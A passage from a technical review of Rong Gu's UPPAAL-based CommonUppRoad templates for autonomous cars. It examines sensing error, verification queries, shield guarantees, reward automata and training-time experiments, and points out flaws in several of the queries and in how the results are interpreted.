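| y (m) | 0.0040 | 0.2155 | 0.1967 |

The calculated position is about 2.4 cm from the true one. A hundred steps would reduce the error to about a tenth of that. The function then stores the results as integers, for example 77250 for the speed and 2155 for y.

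The next call starts from these integers, so errors can build up. The stored speed is 0.025 m/s too low, and if nothing corrects it, the position will be off by another 0.25 m after ten seconds. A real sensor would measure the position again each time.

The function calculates with decimal numbers of type double. According to UPPAAL's documentation, the exhaustive search doesn't support doubles and ignores them, which can lead to unexpected results. In Gu's template, doubles exist only while sense() is running, and the state stores only integers. A designer can check that the search handles the doubles properly by stepping through one reading in UPPAAL's simulator and comparing the stored integers with a hand calculation like the one above.

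Jerk and turning rate are also stored as integers, so the program must convert them before using them. If it used the stored jerk of −20000 directly, the acceleration would change by −1,000 m/s² in the first step.

### Four queries before learning

Training a driver wastes time if the model is too inaccurate or contains no safe route, so Gu proposes running four queries first. In UPPAAL's notation, E means "for some run", A means "for every run", [] means "in all states", <> means "in at least one state", and an exclamation mark means "not".

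| Query | UPPAAL notation | What to change if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a sensor error | Pr[<=MAXT], for a difference above a threshold | sense more often, store more decimals or integrate in smaller steps |
| Existence of a safe path | E[] !collide() && !offroad() | decide more often, change or add actions, or extend the time limit |
| Existence of a safe path to the goal | E<> !collide() && !offroad() && goal() | the same |
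| Shield | control: A[] !collide() && !offroad() | decide more often or change the car's behaviour |

The first query runs simulations and estimates the probability that a hybrid clock and its integer copy differ by more than a threshold at some point before the horizon, MAXT. The other three search exhaustively and use only the integers. If the estimated probability is too high, running the other queries is pointless, because a route that is safe according to the integer values may be unsafe for the continuous car.

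"Sensor error" here also includes the age of the reading, because the integers stay the same between readings while the hybrid clocks keep changing. At 8 m/s with a sensing period of 0.5 s, the integer and clock positions differ by about 4 m just before each reading, even if the calculation is perfect. With a threshold of 0.1 m, the query would report an error in every run unless the car sensed every 0.0125 s. The threshold should therefore be at least the highest relevant speed times the sensing period, plus an allowance for calculation errors.

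The second query checks whether at least one run stays safe throughout. According to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, such a run can also end in a state with no outgoing transitions, so a model would pass even if a modelling mistake stopped the car's automata after one step. The designer can catch this mistake with the query A[] not deadlock, unless the model is supposed to stop at its horizon.

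The third query has a more serious weakness because E<> only tests the last state of a run. As printed, the query accepts a run in which the car drives through another vehicle and then reaches the goal. One remedy is to add a variable that becomes true at the first collision or departure from the road and stays true. The query then checks whether the car can reach the goal with this variable still false. Without the variable, a failed query still proves that the model has no safe path to the goal, but a successful query doesn't prove that it has one.

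If the second or third query fails, learning can't find a safe route with the same actions and periods either, but different actions or periods may help. For example, a car that decides every two seconds may have to start turning either too early or too late to fit through a gap in traffic, while one that decides every second may be able to turn at a suitable moment. Extending the time limit helps when the car is safe but can't reach its goal in time.

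The fourth query computes the shield. Its first word, control, makes UPPAAL search for a strategy that works whatever the environment does, and UPPAAL returns the most permissive one. This strategy doesn't require progress, so a car can follow it by waiting forever. UPPAAL can also search for a strategy that guarantees reaching a goal, but that strategy gives only one action per state, which leaves a learner nothing to choose.

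If the first three queries succeed and the fourth fails, another vehicle can force the car off the path that the earlier queries found. Suppose a car can overtake safely only if the oncoming driver slows down. The second query succeeds because it only requires one safe outcome, and the oncoming driver may slow down in that outcome. The fourth fails if the car has no safe way to abandon the manoeuvre. Gu suggests shortening the decision periods or changing the car's behaviour.

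If all other vehicles follow recorded trajectories and nothing else in the model is uncertain, a safe path is also a strategy, because the car can follow it. The fourth query should then succeed whenever the second does, but it is still useful because it finds all the other safe actions, which the learner needs.

The designer can also use the queries to choose the decision period. Gu advises starting with a long period, so the designer first runs the fourth query with one. If it finds a shield, learning can refine each piece of the journey between decision points. With five actions, a horizon of 12 s and a decision every 3 s, there are 5⁴ = 625 action sequences. If the car then decides every 0.5 s, each 3 s piece has 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences from a given starting state, compared with about 6 × 10¹⁶ if the whole journey is refined at once. Each refined piece must end in a state from which the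 next one can start safely.

### What the shield guarantees

If the fourth query succeeds, it proves that a car that starts in the model's initial state and always takes an action the shield allows will keep collide() and offroad() false in every state of the integer model that the search can reach, whatever the other vehicles do within the model. The car's integers change only when sense() runs, so these states describe the car only at those moments. The proof does not directly cover the hybrid clocks, because the search ignores them.

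The first query can connect the two copies if the designer uses the same threshold, e, for both tests. Here e is the largest difference the designer will accept between the real distance to an obstacle and the stored one. If collide() counts every stored distance of e or less as a collision, the shield keeps the stored distance above e at every reading, and it stays above e until the next one. As long as the two distances never differ by more than e, the real distance is always above 0, including between readings.

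The continuous car can therefore crash only in a run where the difference exceeds e at some point, so the probability of a crash is at most the probability of such an error. This bound holds only if the simulations use the same shield and driver as the finished car, because a random driver may produce errors in different situations. The query also has to compare distances to the obstacles, not only the car's own position.

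The first query can only estimate this probability. To show with 99% confidence that it is below one in 10,000, the designer needs about 46,000 simulated runs without an error. The other vehicles behave randomly in these runs, so the runs may not include a rare manoeuvre that causes a large error.

If a car approaches a parked vehicle at 8 m/s and senses every 0.5 s, the margin e must be a little over 4 m. That is twice the margin needed in the previous section, because the query compares the real distance with the latest reading instead of the nearest one. Sensing every 0.1 s reduces the margin to just over 0.8 m.

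Replacing the estimate with a proof would require an upper bound on the difference over the whole horizon that includes the integration error, the lost decimals and the age of the reading. The limits on jerk and turning rate make it possible to calculate this bound, but it grows with the horizon because sense() never corrects its earlier errors.

Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the simplified equations in Dynamics. They allow the heading to change at speed 0, so the modelled car could turn on the spot unless the designer rules this out. They also leave out tyre grip. At 30 m/s, a turning rate of 0.4 radians per second requires a sideways acceleration of 12 m/s², more than the tyres can provide even on a good dry road. The shield could allow this turn to avoid a collision, although a real car would skid.

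## What the experiments with the two-period templates measured

Gu tested the new templates on a single CommonRoad scenario, in which a car enters an intersection, turns left and drives to a goal area. He compared ways of training the car in one experiment and deliberately worsened its sensing in another. He ran both on a MacBook Pro with an M2 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory, using UPPAAL 5.1.0-beta5.

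In both experiments, a car has collided with an obstacle when the distance between them is less than the collision distance, TD. A car closer than 3 × TD is in an unsafe situation, which reduces its reward.

The exhaustive search took 34.8 seconds to compute a shield. The two quicker checks, for a safe path and for a safe path to the goal, took less than 3 seconds together. They are meant to prevent pointless training, but the left turn has safe paths to its goal, so both searches could stop at the first one they found. When no such path exists, the tool must search every reachable state, so the checks are slowest in the cases where they would prevent training. The 3-second timing doesn't include such a case.

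### Reward automata

A learning algorithm maximises a single number, but a car has several objectives. Gu uses safety, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. Poorly chosen rewards lead to bad driving. For example, if a car loses 1 point for each second of waiting and 100 for a crash, then behind a permanent obstacle it scores higher by crashing than by waiting for two minutes.

The usual solution is a reward function, a formula that scores the car's situation. Gu's formula is

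10 × safe + (5 + 100 × goal) × prog + comf

Each variable is 1 or 0. The variable safe is 1 if the car keeps its distance from obstacles, prog is 1 if it is getting closer to the goal, comf is 1 if it avoids strong acceleration and sharp turns, and goal is 1 inside the goal area. A car that makes safe, comfortable progress scores 16. Waiting at a safe distance scores 11, more than the 6 for advancing too close to another vehicle. With the goal bonus, however, a car that arrives too close to another vehicle scores 106, more than one that waits safely outside the goal area.

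A reward automaton runs alongside the model of the car, and its current location determines how the rewards change. Gu's example has four locations and keeps running totals for safety, comfort and progress, each in a hybrid clock. During normal driving, all three totals grow by 1 per time unit. If the car drives uncomfortably or moves away from the goal, the automaton switches to a location where the comfort or progress total falls. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety total falls and the other two stay constant. The learner maximises the sum of the totals. Eight time units of normal driving followed by two too close to an obstacle give 3 × 8 − 2 = 22, compared with 30 for ten units of normal driving.

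A collision divides the safety total by a large number, such as 100. This is a penalty only if the total is positive. A car that drives normally for two time units and then spends seven too close to an obstacle has a safety total of −5, and a collision would improve it to −0.05. Subtracting a fixed amount instead would avoid this problem. The problem doesn't arise under a shield.

Since the automaton is part of the UPPAAL model, a designer can check it before training. One of Gu's queries checks whether the automaton is always in the right location when the car is too close to an obstacle. Another checks whether the weighted sum of the totals is always 0 or less in that location, so that other rewards can't make up for unsafe driving. The example automaton would fail the second query with any positive weights, because each total is 8 after eight units of normal driving and getting too close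 doesn't reset the totals. A designer could reset them when the car gets too close, or require only that the sum falls while the car stays too close.

The queries can also contain mistakes. The comfort query is meant to detect acceleration above 80% of the maximum, but it doesn't use the absolute value, so emergency braking, which is a large negative acceleration, counts as comfortable.

The queries on the reward automaton took less than 20 seconds. Gu says they helped him choose the weights in the reward function by revealing cases where the reward for progress outweighed the penalty for unsafe driving. The results for the reward function therefore depend partly on the automaton.

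### What shortened the training

Gu trained the car with Q-learning in four ways, with or without a shield and with either kind of reward. The last column of the table gives the learning time plus the time to compute the shield.

| Shield | Reward | Episodes | Learning | Shield and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | automaton | 20 | 15.1 s | 49.9 s |
| yes | function | 20 | 16.0 s | 50.8 s |
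| no | automaton | 20 | 15.1 s | 15.1 s |
| no | function | 500 | 310.8 s | 310.8 s |

The shield made learning about 19 times faster with the reward function, or six times faster if the time to compute the shield is included. It saved no learning time with the reward automaton. The automaton made a large difference only when there was no shield. In this scenario, the shield or the automaton alone was enough to reduce training to 20 episodes.

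Nearly all of the difference in time comes from the number of episodes. Each episode took between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds in all four cases, but the slowest method used 25 times as many. Gu attributes the extra episodes to the lack of a shield to restrict the search and to a reward function that guides the learner less efficiently than the automaton. He gives only one time for each combination, and Q-learning makes random choices, so the gap between 15.1 and 16.0 seconds may be due to chance.

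The 15.1 seconds for the automaton without a shield exclude the safety check that such a strategy needs afterwards. If that check took less than 34.8 seconds, the automaton alone would be the fastest option. But a designer who changes the reward can train again under the same shield, whereas every strategy learned without one needs its own safety check.

### Whether separate periods made the work easier

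Gu writes that using different periods for deciding and sensing "greatly eases the computational effort" of computing shields and learning, and that the new method performed better than the first version of CommonUppRoad in the experiments.

The experiments don't test the first claim, because all four training methods use the same model and no run changes only the decision period. The differences in the table come from the shield and the reward.

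The comparison with the first version is no clearer. With the old templates, the slowest shield that Gu and colleagues computed took 28.9 seconds, and learning under it took another 24.6 seconds. With the new templates, the shield took 34.8 seconds, 20% longer, and learning took 15.1 seconds. Neither difference shows much about the templates, because the setups also differed. The old experiments had a horizon of ten time units, cars that started close to their goals, only two turning speeds and a computer with an M2 chip instead of an M2 Pro. The learning times also depend on the number of episodes and the reward.

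The new templates allow both a longer decision period, which reduces the number of action sequences, and a finer range of actions, which increases it. These effects can cancel out. The table gives the maximum number of sequences for a horizon of ten time units.

| Actions per decision | Decision period | Action sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 9,765,625 |
| 9 | 2 | 59,049 |
| 25 | 2 | 9,765,625 |
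| 81 | 2 | about 3.5 billion |

Doubling the decision period while increasing the number of actions from 5 to 25 gains nothing by this measure. Gu's table of computing times omits the number of actions, the decision period and the horizon, all of which are needed to judge the new templates.

His claim is still plausible for a car that steers among vehicles on recorded trajectories, where a longer decision period saves the most. Testing it would require computing the shield for the same left turn with several decision periods, keeping the actions, sensing period and horizon fixed. Setting the sensing and decision periods equal would reproduce the first version's restriction.

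### What the sensor test shows

For the sensor test, Gu reduced the number of stored decimal places from four to one and lengthened the sensing period to two time units. He computed a shield, simulated 100 runs under it and plotted the car's distance to an obstacle. In the first two of three settings, the distance sometimes fell below 3 × TD even though the car followed the shield. It never did in the third setting, which he used for the training experiments. He concludes that the first two settings had too few decimal places or too long a sensing period.

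The breaches alone don't prove this, because the shield forbids only collisions and leaving the road, not coming within 3 × TD of another vehicle. If TD is 2 m, the test counts any distance below 6 m as a failure, but the shield allows the car to pass another vehicle at 3 m, as would a shield based on perfectly accurate data. In the simulations, the car also picks at random from the actions the shield allows, so nothing makes it keep extra distance.

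A distance below TD would be much stronger evidence. If the hybrid clocks put the car closer than TD while the stored integers put it further away, the shield has relied on wrong data. The 3 × TD threshold would also make sense if the shield kept the stored distance above 3 × TD and the test looked for real distances below TD, because errors of up to 2 × TD would then be harmless. The query from the previous section that compares the two copies of the car's state is an even more direct test, but the plotted results don't use it.

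The coarse settings may well be inadequate. If a time unit is one second and the car senses every two units, a car at 8 m/s travels 16 m between readings, far enough for the model to miss a collision. The three plots also suggest that the settings affect how close the car gets. However, changing a setting changes the shield as well as the accuracy of the data. The car can decide only right after a reading, so sensing every two time units also forces decisions to be at least two units apart, which by itself changes how the car drives.

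The third setting isn't proved safe either. If 100 runs contain no breach, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of all runs would have one.

Gu also prints a query for the probability of a breach, but it tests whether the distance is *at least* 3 × TD at some moment. A car that starts far from the obstacle satisfies this immediately. The query should test for a distance below 3 × TD. His conclusion rests on the plots, so this mistake doesn't affect it.

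### Later measurements of period length

No published experiment seems to vary the decision period of a UPPAAL driving model and measure the time to compute a shield. dblp's list of Rong Gu's publications (*Rong Gu 0002*), last updated in December 2025, has no later paper on CommonUppRoad. However, the list omits the paper with the left-turn experiment, so it may be missing others.

The left-turn paper came out of SATISFIES, a Swedish research project planned to run from September 2024 to August 2026. Gu's home page, *Can we model check the world?*, lists Volvo Car, Zenseact and Mimer Information Technology as the project's industrial partners. Mälardalen University's project description, *Holistic Synthesis and Verification for Safe and Secure Autonomous Vehicles*, sets out plans for algorithms that can compute controllers for problems of industrial size, but gives no measurements.

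The timing results that Brorholt and colleagues published for Uppaal Coshy in 2025 compare different models, not different periods. A 2023 experiment by Brorholt and colleagues is an example of a useful series of measurements, because they computed shields for the bouncing ball with the same cells each time and changed only the number of sample points per variable.

| Sample points per variable | Time to compute the shield | Result of the tests |
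|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 4 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| 8 | 4 min 2 s | no unsafe run found |
| 16 | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run found |

The setting that was fastest to compute gave an unsafe shield, and the slowest took five times as long as the four-point setting without any visible gain. A series of experiments on decision periods would likewise need to record both the computing time and whether a usable shield exists, because a long period can shorten the search by leaving the car without a safe strategy.

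Researchers outside the UPPAAL community have measured how period length affects control and learning. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) explains that short periods make learning harder because more decisions fit into the same amount of time, so it is more difficult to tell which of them led to the reward. Gu similarly warns that a learner may spend too much time on trivial behaviour when decision periods are very short.

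The engine paper also describes a problem with comparing decision periods. Many learning algorithms multiply future rewards by a discount factor γ for each step, which gives them an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is ten steps, which is 10 s at a decision period of 1 s but only 1 s at a period of 0.1 s. The learner with the shorter period may do worse for that reason alone. Keeping the 10 s horizon at the shorter period requires raising γ to 0.99.

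*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) tested a program that plays a shooting game. The program held each action for 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 ticks of the game clock, where eight ticks last 229 ms, and the best hold time differed between scenes. The experiment also compared a long decision period with a delay. In one scene, a controller that held each fresh decision for eight ticks scored 35.1 points more than one that acted on every tick but used decisions eight ticks old. In another scene, the difference was inconclusive.

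In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a learning agent chooses both its action and the time until its next decision, and a shield intervenes when necessary. On a pendulum task, the agent averaged 0.396 s between decisions. With the interval fixed at 0.40 s, close to that average, the shield intervened on 80.6% of steps. Each intervention reset the interval to the shortest allowed, so a standard controller was making decisions at the highest rate for most of the run. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, a fixed interval of 0.32 s worked as well as the learned one and needed no interventions. Both comparisons come from a single training run per method.

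The pendulum result matters for driving because a car also needs to decide more often in some places than in others. Gu's Timer uses constant periods, so a designer who wants frequent decisions at the stop line and few on the empty road after it has to divide the journey into stages or change the template.
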